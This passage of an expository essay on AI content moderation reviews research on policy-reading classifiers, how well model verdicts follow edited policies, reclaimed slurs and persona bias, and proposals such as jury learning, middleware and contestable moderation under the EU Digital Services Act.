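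People who apply a rule can also come to believe that it is wrong. A moderator who has removed the same harmless joke 50 times may complain to her manager, quietly let the next one through, resign or talk to a newspaper. Meta employees were the source of the Guardian's story about its moderation. Outsourced moderators with strict targets have little freedom to do any of this, and some moderators will object to good rules. A classifier's output can show uncertainty about a label, but not that the label should no longer be followed. As language models take over more of the reviews, fewer employees will see enough removed posts to notice a problem.

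## Can a classifier that reads a written policy avoid the problem?

A classifier that reads a written policy receives the rules with each post and returns a verdict and, if asked, a reason. Unlike a classifier trained on labels, it has rules that people can read and edit. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this approach removes the need to label examples, so an operator can change a rule by editing a document.

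In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to classify text by reading a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises operators to write an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and four to six short examples. A forum's rule on blasphemy might define it as using a sacred name as a swearword, add that criticism of a religion is allowed, and give an example of each.

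### Changing a rule by deleting a line

A classifier trained on past examples can keep removing a mild blasphemy after a forum's members stop minding it, until new examples outnumber the old ones. If the classifier reads a written policy instead, the forum can delete the line about blasphemy, and the model will judge the next post by the new text. The forum can also test a draft policy on last month's posts to see which decisions would change before adopting it.

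A classifier that reads a written policy is a strong answer to Binns and colleagues' claim that a classifier holds future speech to past judgements. Their argument depended on how a program learns from labels, whereas this kind of classifier applies the current policy. OpenAI reports that its in-house version lets it update live policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. If the operator publishes the policy, members can also see what changed.

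Being able to edit a policy quickly helps only once the operator knows that a rule is out of date. With either kind of classifier, the only people likely to complain would be those whose posts were deleted as blasphemy. A written policy can also go unedited for as long as a dataset can. Meta kept its written rule on "shaheed" for four years after beginning to reconsider it.

Adding a rule may take longer to have an effect than dropping one. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on every post, OpenAI suggests using small trained classifiers to choose which posts it checks. If the forum trained such a filter to look for insults and blasphemy, and then adds a rule against jokes about accents, the filter may send few of those jokes to the model. The new rule would have little effect until somebody retrained the filter. Dropping the blasphemy rule would work at once, since the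 filter would still send blasphemous posts to the model, which would allow them.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator that cares most about accuracy therefore still has a reason to collect labels.

### Does the verdict follow the text?

Editing the policy changes moderation only if the model's verdicts change with it. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested this on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find each model's default verdicts, they first asked it whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets, without any criteria. They then gave it either a looser policy, which removed only posts that explicitly dehumanise people for characteristics such as race or religion, or a stricter one, which removed anything that could be considered offensive.

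For the looser policy, they looked at the tweets that the model had removed by default, and for the stricter one at those it had allowed. They called the share of these verdicts that changed the override success rate:

override success rate = changed verdicts / default verdicts that conflict with the policy.

Llama removed 373 tweets by default and allowed 190 of them (51 per cent) under the looser policy. Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 1,500 examples labelled according to the target policy.

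| Model | Looser policy | Stricter policy | Stricter policy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 48% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 58% | 12% |

Fine-tuning on the stricter policy thus seems to have made the models less likely to follow it. But the measure counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, even where the verdict should not have changed. Earlier raters had sorted the tweets into hate speech, offensive and neither. Most of the 127 tweets that Llama allowed by default were in the "neither" group, which should stay up under the stricter policy according to Barreto and colleagues' own key.

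| Raters' label | Tweets Llama first allowed | Correct verdict under the stricter policy | Removed with the policy in the prompt | Removed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4 | remove | 3 | 3 |
| Offensive | 24 | remove | 21 | 19 |
| Neither | 99 | allow | 37 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | | 61 (48%) | 27 (21%) |

By this key, Llama judged 86 of the 127 tweets correctly with the policy in its prompt and 116 after fine-tuning. The override rate fell mainly because the fine-tuned model stopped removing harmless tweets. The key is open to dispute because the policy also told the model to remove a post "when in doubt", so a literal reader might have removed some of the 99. Of the 86 tweets Mistral first allowed, however, 14 should have come down. It removed 13 of them with the policy in its prompt but at most ten after fine-tuning.

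The looser policy gives better evidence of inertia. Its instruction was not to remove a post merely for being rude or vulgar. Llama had removed 176 tweets that raters called offensive but not hateful. With this instruction in its prompt, it still removed 58 of them, about a third. Mistral still removed 34 of 187. An operator that relaxed its rules while using one of these models would still enforce part of a stricter norm than the one in its written policy.

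Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so larger ones may follow instructions better. The default verdicts may also be unreliable, because Barreto and colleagues print the same baseline prompt, an instruction to review a "health claim", for their test on tweets as well as their test on medical claims.

### Training on rules that contradict one another

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a small model to change its judgments when the policy changes. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, they wrote policies ranging from very permissive to very strict, so the same post appeared in the training data as a violation under one policy and as acceptable under another. A model cannot do well on this data by learning what offensive posts look like, because the correct answer depends on the policy.

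In tests on posts and policies kept out of training, CoPE had an F1 score of 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. On uncivil remarks it scored 0.90, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. It did worst on harassment, at 0.73, and the two models tied at 0.84 on an outside hate-speech benchmark. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company that released CoPE, and most of the tests used the team's own policies and labels.

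The method requires policies that different readers apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues set a minimum agreement of 0.9 and concede that highly subjective categories may not reach it. To check a policy, they had a GPT-4-based tool apply two differently worded versions of it, and people mainly reviewed the posts where the results differed. If GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way, the reviewers would probably have missed the error and CoPE would have learned it.

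CoPE therefore works well when people disagree only about which rule to adopt. Forum members who disagree about blasphemy can still agree on what "remove posts that use these five names as swearwords" means, and a model can apply whichever rule the forum chooses. But members also disagree about what a rule against "mockery that demeans believers" covers, and the forum could make that rule precise enough for CoPE only by taking one side.

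### What counts as rude

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy and gave the models versions of that policy ranging from 242 words of brief definitions to a full text of about 3,000 words. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent.

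On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Fewer than 30 of these posts broke the rules, so a few different verdicts could change the scores considerably. Still, the results suggest that current models can apply a long written policy better than a system already in use.

Between 95 and 96 per cent of a model's verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy it received. Most posts are clearly acceptable or clearly forbidden on any reading, so this does not show that the models ignored the text. The disputed posts are among the rest. Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When asked to support their verdicts, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Gemma also classed a crude remark about Christ as intolerance towards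 Christians, while Qwen classed it as rudeness.

Two of the researchers then judged these disputes independently. In the cases that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on which decision was better only 40 per cent of the time. A more accurate model would not remove this problem, since the people who wrote the test often disagreed about which decision was right. An operator that applies Bluesky's text with Gemma 4 enforces a stricter rule against rudeness than one that applies the same text with Qwen 3.5. Fasching and Lelkes found that in older systems, too, changing the prompt made little difference but changing the model made a large one.

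Safety training on a fixed list of harms can make a model harder to adapt to a different policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two models. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, scored 0.24 on the random posts, while Llama 4, a general model, scored 0.44.

Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes, which they call an open question. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a more direct test, using 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change label after a policy change. The operator edits a library of past cases, and the system labels each new post by a vote among the labels of similar cases. This avoids retraining, but the result again depends on whose judgements the labels record.

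### Reclaimed slurs and the limits of definitions

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for a written policy because the same word can express friendship or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

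About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For the three slurs combined, agreement with the communities' majority verdicts ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

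The systems did best on the b-word. Nearly all of them agreed with the community on the n-word no more often than chance. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and was right 37 per cent of the time overall. Its makers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so this result is evidence only against using it for social media.

The definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. They changed the models' explanations more uniformly. Without the definitions, explanations of reclaimed uses differed from one slur to another, with "affectionately" typical for the b-word. With them, the explanations for all three slurs relied on words from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations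 of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. This comparison is loose, because vocabulary and verdicts have no common scale and a gain of 0.27 is not small. But the explanations support Keydar and colleagues' warning that a model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its verdict. An explanation that repeats the policy is therefore not proof that the model applied it.

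The closest test of editing a policy used ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13 respectively. The statement mostly made the model more lenient overall, which raised its F1 because most of the posts were reclaimed.

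The community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt, which included the definitions, told the models to assume this. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. Several of the models tested are also old.

Platforms often don't know whether the person posting belongs to the group a slur targets. A member of the group and an attacker can post identical sentences, and no wording of the policy will reveal which of them wrote a given post. Facebook makes an exception for people who use a slur about themselves, but a person or a model still has to judge their intention.

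### The same posts, judged from the left and the right

A model's reading of a post can also depend on parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the rules. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six open models short descriptions of invented people and had them answer the Political Compass, a 62-question test of economic and social attitudes, as each person. For each model, they selected 400 descriptions, out of 200,000, that had produced extreme answers. The models then judged posts or memes in those roles.

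Giving the models a persona barely changed their overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8 per cent of the time without a persona and an average of 81.3 per cent across the personas. But Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7 per cent of posts when given the persona of an economically left-wing, socially libertarian person, and 31.5 per cent when given that of a right-wing, authoritarian one.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset's makers had labelled all of these posts hateful, and the table gives the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

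| Target of the attack | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Each persona led the model to flag more attacks on the persona's own side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, whoever the posts targeted. Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models are more partisan in this way, but they tested three text models from two families and could not separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

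The researchers chose extreme partisan personas to make differences easy to see. No sensible operator would use them, so ordinary prompts should produce smaller gaps. Still, an operator comparing only overall accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong. Leaving out the persona doesn't make a model neutral either. With no policy or persona, Barreto and colleagues' two models removed 373 and 414 of the same 500 tweets.

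### Who writes the text

A written policy can be clear to users and still work badly for a model. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini several versions of one policy that differed in style but hardly in meaning, and had it classify 2,115 requests for music playlists. The model did best with a version that used headings and bullet points and worst with a wordy one. With two other versions, its overall accuracy was the same, about 79 per cent, but it got different requests right.

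Policy writers therefore have a reason to choose whatever wording the model handles best. Palla and colleagues worry that operators will go further and drop rules that depend on context because a model applies them poorly. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms. OpenAI's guide tells operators to avoid words like "generally" and "usually". Avoiding them makes verdicts more consistent but removes the room for disagreement that vague words leave in a law. The guide also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

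The model may also receive a different text from the one users read. The guide says gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) works best. The hate speech section of Facebook's policy alone has about 1,300 words. Whoever shortens an operator's rules for the model decides which exceptions to keep. An operator may also keep its detailed instructions private. Majumdar and colleagues had to use a commercial tool's rules in part of their test because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow.

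Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that the operator's policy is only one layer of instructions. The model's developer can add instructions that take priority over it. Running an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard avoids a hidden prompt but not the developer's influence through training. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an in-house tool that it had trained by rewarding matches with human experts' judgements about how policies apply. The verdicts therefore still depend on past human judgements, though these are about how to apply a policy instead of labels for one fixed standard.

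Many operators will not write a policy from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A small forum benefits a good deal because it can read and edit every line, which Perspective's users could not do. But Wisniak warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which most platforms adapt a few base models and so inherit the same choices about speech. If many forums start from the same ready-made text, their written rules will also become more alike.

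Neumann and colleagues are most concerned about communities that govern themselves, where volunteers write the rules and argue over hard cases. Once a model applies those rules, the volunteers may reword them whenever it misreads a sentence, and again when a new model misreads a different one. Some changes in the guidelines would then result from new model releases rather than from changes in what members find acceptable.

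## Can moderation be designed for disagreement and revision?

A forum that gives a language model a written policy can change the policy in a minute, but it still applies one policy to everybody and has to find out when that policy is out of date. Some designs address the first problem by letting the operator or the users choose whose standard applies to a post, which responds to Binns and colleagues' claim that a classifier takes a side. Other designs help people find and reopen old judgements, which responds to the claim that a classifier applies past judgements to future speech.

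### Choosing a jury

Gordon's earlier study measured how much disagreement a majority label hides, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a classifier that keeps that disagreement. The model predicts how each rater would score a comment they have never seen, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will enjoy. It uses the text of the comment, the rater's other scores, and facts such as the rater's race, gender, politics and whether religion matters to them. The data came from 17,280 people, five of whom scored each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

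The program classifies a new comment in four steps.

1. The operator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men.
2. The program draws raters at random who fit the seats, predicts each one's score and averages the twelve.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages.
4. It calls the comment toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

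Suppose a post mocks a religion, and the model predicts an average score of 1.6 from religious jurors and 0.6 from the others. With *r* religious jurors among the twelve, the jury's average is

[1.6*r* + 0.6(12 − *r*)] / 12 = 0.6 + *r*/12.

With four religious jurors, the score is 0.93 and the post stays up, but a fifth raises the score to 1.02 and the post comes down. The program can also search for the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse a verdict, which here is a single seat. An operator can vary the seats by subject, for example by reserving some for women when a post is about women's rights.

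The model predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The error fell most for black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries for an invented platform, and analysed the choices of 16 of them. About 74 per cent of the original raters were white, and the share of non-white people on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as large as among those raters. On average, 13.6 per cent of the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, and 37.2 per cent of the time about the rest.

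Some of those changes may come from the new model rather than the juries. The standard classifier was a different model, and the new one was better even at predicting the average score of ordinary raters. Running two different juries on the same model would have isolated the effect of jury composition.

Somebody also has to choose the jury. Most of the 16 moderators aimed for diversity, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked, but another operator could choose only people who share his views. Gordon and colleagues concede that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to evade blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side excludes a juror for a forbidden reason. Jury learning therefore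 doesn't make the classifier neutral, but it replaces a hidden choice of side with a list that people can read and dispute.

It does less to address the second claim. Simulated jurors don't deliberate, so they can't persuade one another. If a person stops minding blasphemy after rating the comments, her simulated juror will keep voting against it until someone asks her again.

### How many seats for each view?

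The operator has to decide how many seats each view gets because, as Binns and colleagues concede, no formula determines how far a classifier must reflect each viewpoint. If a quarter of a forum's members are religious, seats in proportion to membership would give them three of the twelve jurors, and the mockery would stay up. Equal seats for both camps, which are also defensible, would give them six, and the mockery would come down.

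Binns and colleagues think the answer depends on whether a community wants varied discussion or a uniform "safe space", which they accept as legitimate. A support group for survivors of abuse does not need jurors who think jokes about abuse are harmless. Its classifier would still favor one view, but its lack of neutrality is not an objection because members joined the group for that view.

### Separate rules for separate communities

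People who disagree about the rules can also run separate forums. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks that work this way. Reddit sets some rules for the whole site, and the volunteers who run each forum add their own, so a forum for cat photographs can ban pictures of dogs. Mastodon is made up of independently run servers, each with its own rules. Users choose which server to join, and a server's operators can cut its connection to another server whose posts they find objectionable.

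Suppose 600 of a site's 1,000 members want to allow mockery of religion and 400 want it removed. A single rule disappoints at least 400 people, while two forums with opposite rules could suit everyone. But members also disagree about swearing, slurs and politics. Two yes-or-no questions would take four forums to cover every combination of answers, and ten questions would take 1,024, more than the site has members. People who want others to talk to will have to accept some rules they dislike, and Binns and colleagues' first claim also applies inside each forum.

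Such communities also depend on the company that hosts them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, recall that Reddit removed some volunteer moderators after they closed their forums to protest the company's new prices for access to its data.

### Filters that users choose

A user who wants to stay on one large network could choose a filter instead. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", services from outside companies that sit between a platform and its users. One person might subscribe to a church's filter and another to a civil rights group's. Fukuyama's main concern was the platforms' power over political debate. Stanford HAI's *Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online* quotes his view that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide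 what to amplify or suppress.

Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, later favoured a lighter version of middleware. Platforms would keep filtering pornography, graphic violence and incitement, because that work is difficult and expensive, and middleware would handle political content. He acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as political and left open whether middleware should block posts or only label them. Users would still be partly subject to the platform's judgement, because middleware cannot restore posts the platform has deleted.

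Bluesky comes closest to a full-scale trial. Services called labelers attach tags such as "rude" or "intolerant" to posts on the network, and users can usually choose whether to hide posts with a given tag, see a warning or ignore it. Anyone can run a labeler. But *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own labeler covers every user from the start, while people must subscribe to the others, which limits their reach.

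Singh and colleagues examined 10.7 million labels that the company's service attached to posts in 2025. About nine in ten were for pornography or other sexual content. The service typically labelled pornography within seconds but took a median of 8.4 days to label a post as rude, by which time most readers had probably moved on. The researchers agreed with 83.7 per cent of the labels they sampled. In 1,000 random posts, however, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement, so a user who likes blunt argument might think the service missed fewer posts.

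Outside labelers have had mixed results. Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer teams struggled to keep up with requests and that some labeling projects broke up over disagreements about moderation. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) suggested that such services might end up covering niche subjects while Bluesky handled most sensitive content.

Volunteers have been more active in building custom feeds, which select posts for people to read. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 26 people who build them or the tools behind them. The builders work unpaid, pay for servers and other costs themselves, and receive little feedback from readers. People who ran moderation filters would probably face the same difficulties, as well as complaints from authors whose posts they hid.

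Many users may never choose a filter. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report a randomised trial with 100,000 members of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. The site hid some offensive comments that members had reported and offered a switch to show them. People used the switch less than 1 per cent of the times it appeared. The switch worked for only one post at a time, so people might take more trouble over a lasting choice between rival filters. If they do not, whoever sets the default takes a side on behalf of nearly everyone.

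### What a personal filter cannot do

If someone posts a teacher's home address and urges people to harass her, her filter can hide the post from her, but everyone else can still read it. Hogg and colleagues make this objection to middleware. It also applies to Waldron's example of the sign telling people not to serve Muslims. A filter would hide the sign from the father, but the shopkeepers would still see it.

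Hiding offensive posts doesn't seem to discourage people from writing them. In Nextdoor's second trial, the site scored posts with Perspective almost immediately and hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of 50,000 members. These members saw 95 per cent fewer offensive posts than another 50,000 whose feeds the site left alone. Yet Grüning and Katsaros found no significant difference between the two groups in how often they visited, how much they wrote or how many offensive posts they wrote.

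That result also weakens the argument that offensive posts drive people away, at least for borderline posts on a network where neighbours use their real names. Averages over 50,000 people could still hide a large effect on the few people the posts attacked.

Separate filters may also divide the public. Hogg and colleagues warn that people who choose their own filters could meet fewer opposing views and lose the shared information that democratic debate needs. Fukuyama accepted that middleware might deepen polarisation for some. But Binns and colleagues point out that a single standard can also divide people, if those with certain views feel unwelcome and leave. Neither risk has been reliably measured. Fraser's separate publics eventually took their arguments to everyone else, so people with different filters would also need a common forum.

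### Judging old posts again

A filter from a church or a civil rights group can go out of date just as a platform's can. An operator can find out whether opinion has changed by asking new raters about old posts.

Each year, a forum could mix recent posts with posts from earlier years and have raters label them, recruiting the raters the same way every time. The raters would not see a post's date, its earlier label or whether the forum had removed it. The forum would keep each year's labels as a separate, dated test set and test the classifier on all of them. The pattern of results would help explain the classifier's errors.

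| Old posts, judged again | Classifier on new posts | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels unchanged | Agrees with raters | No important change |
| Labels unchanged | Often disagrees | New words or new kinds of post |
| Labels changed | Often disagrees | Changed norms, or a different mix of raters |

To tell whether norms or the mix of raters has shifted, the forum could have raters judge some posts on which opinion should hardly change, such as direct threats and polite thanks. If ratings of those posts differ too, the panel or the question put to raters has probably changed.

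Large changes are cheap to detect. If objections to a mild blasphemy fall from 70 to 30 per cent, 100 judgements in each round will show it. A fall from 52 to 48 per cent also reverses the majority verdict, but it is much harder to see. With *n* independent judgements in each round, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical error from chance, is about

√(0.5 / *n*).

This is 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 judgements and 1 point for 5,000, so a four-point fall would be doubtful with 1,000 judgements and clear with 5,000. A real survey would need more judgements, because several from the same person are not independent.

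Raters' opinions may differ from readers' reactions, and a platform gets no reactions to posts that nobody sees. It could therefore leave up a random sample of borderline posts, but that would treat people who wrote similar posts differently. Nextdoor's second trial suggests a fairer method. The site hid the same posts from some readers and showed them to others.

Suppose a forum shows each of 100 blasphemous posts to 200 members and receives 60 reports, or three per 1,000 readings. In its latest survey, 70 per cent of members found jokes about accents offensive, and those jokes receive seven reports per 1,000 readings. If offended readers are equally likely to report either kind of post, about 30 per cent of members object to the blasphemy. The forum should leave threats and attacks on named people out of the sample, because showing them would harm the targets.

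### A rival algorithm

The "contesting algorithms" that Elkin-Koren and Perel propose would work as follows.

1. The platform's classifier marks a post for removal.
2. A second system, which applies values declared by independent bodies such as civil society groups or courts, judges the same post.
3. If the second system agrees, the platform removes the post.
4. If it disagrees, the platform postpones the removal until a person, or a formula that combines the two scores, resolves the conflict.
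5. The operators update both systems with the result.

On a forum whose classifier still removes 2,000 blasphemous posts a month, a second system trained on recent labels would allow most of them. An operator could hardly overlook so many disagreements about one phrase. Elkin-Koren and Perel hope that such a record would let the public see and debate the choices behind a platform's removals, but they do not want the law to dictate those choices. If the second system had learned from equally old labels, however, the comparison would reveal nothing.

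The design also checks only posts that the platform wants to remove, so it could help relax a rule but not tighten one. The jokes about accents would never reach the second system. If a formula resolves the conflicts, somebody has to decide how much each score counts, which means taking a side again. If both systems keep learning from the same resolved cases, they may come to agree, and the design would lose the disagreements that make it useful. The independent bodies could prevent this by continuing to train their system on their own judgements.

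Elkin-Koren and Perel also propose a separation of functions, modelled on the separation of powers. Platforms now use the same software to target advertising, personalise what people see and enforce rules about speech. Instead, an independent public system would find and remove unlawful posts, while each platform kept applying its own rules with its own software. The public could then examine how the system interpreted the law without interference from the platform's commercial interests. But many crude jokes and insults are lawful, so platforms would still decide most disputes about offensive speech.

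### Complaints under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, already gives users some ways to object. Article 14 requires companies to explain their moderation rules in clear language, including how they use algorithms and human review, and to tell users about significant changes. Companies must also apply the rules objectively and proportionately, and take due account of fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

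When a company removes a post or makes it harder to find, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The company must name the law or rule it thinks the post broke and explain why, so a toxicity score alone would not be enough. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the post or making the decision.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, although small companies are exempt. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent certified body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

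These articles help people correct mistakes more than change rules. Under Article 20, a platform must reverse a removal if the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. Users who admit breaking a rule but think it is outdated have little basis for a complaint, unless they can argue that enforcing it disregards their fundamental rights. Platforms must also announce significant changes to their terms, but this duty probably does not cover retraining a classifier on new labels.

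Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts this at about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested within the platforms. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the error rate across all decisions may differ. The total includes decisions about accounts, and the figures do not isolate offensive speech.

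One of the independent bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reports. It found that platforms had repeatedly left up hateful posts and wrongly deleted legitimate ones. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it accepts disputes about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed, so both offended readers and authors can bring complaints.

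Platforms could learn more from appeals by asking their human reviewers both whether the post broke the rule and whether the rule should forbid it. If reviewers in hundreds of similar cases said that the post broke the rule but that the rule should not forbid it, the operator would have a reason to reconsider the rule. A reversal rate alone cannot provide that reason.

### Disputing a rule together

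If a platform deletes 1,000 posts that use a reclaimed insult, each user may appeal separately and lose because the rule forbids the word, without getting a hearing on whether the rule is right. Cohen and Suzor argue that companies should be open to "public contestability", meaning that groups can challenge a company's decisions and expect a response. The Digital Services Act lets a non-profit organisation complain on a user's behalf, but the complaint still concerns a particular decision.

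Few people have the time or expertise to challenge a company alone, so they need to be able to organise to do it effectively. Cohen and Suzor want groups to take part in writing the rules as well as in appeals. They would also divide power within and around companies, so that auditors and safety staff could object without fear of dismissal. Twitter dissolved its advisory Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership. Critics also need information that the company doesn't control, such as public incident reports or the data that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows some researchers to obtain.

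Cohen and Suzor consider opinion polls and citizens' panels useful but insufficient. A majority may not recognise a threat that only a minority experiences. A company that runs a panel can keep awkward questions off the agenda, and the panel's agreed conclusions may hide the objections of people who were left out or outnumbered.

Collective challenges to platform rules also favor some groups over others. Campaigners against platforms' restrictions on images of women's nipples used petitions, protests and celebrity support to win small changes. Companies also pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue, which a small congregation or a scattered minority may not do. Cohen and Suzor recommend choosing participants by objective criteria instead of by company invitation. They also suggest letting members of rule-making bodies publish dissents, so that people who later want to reopen a rule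 can read the original objections.
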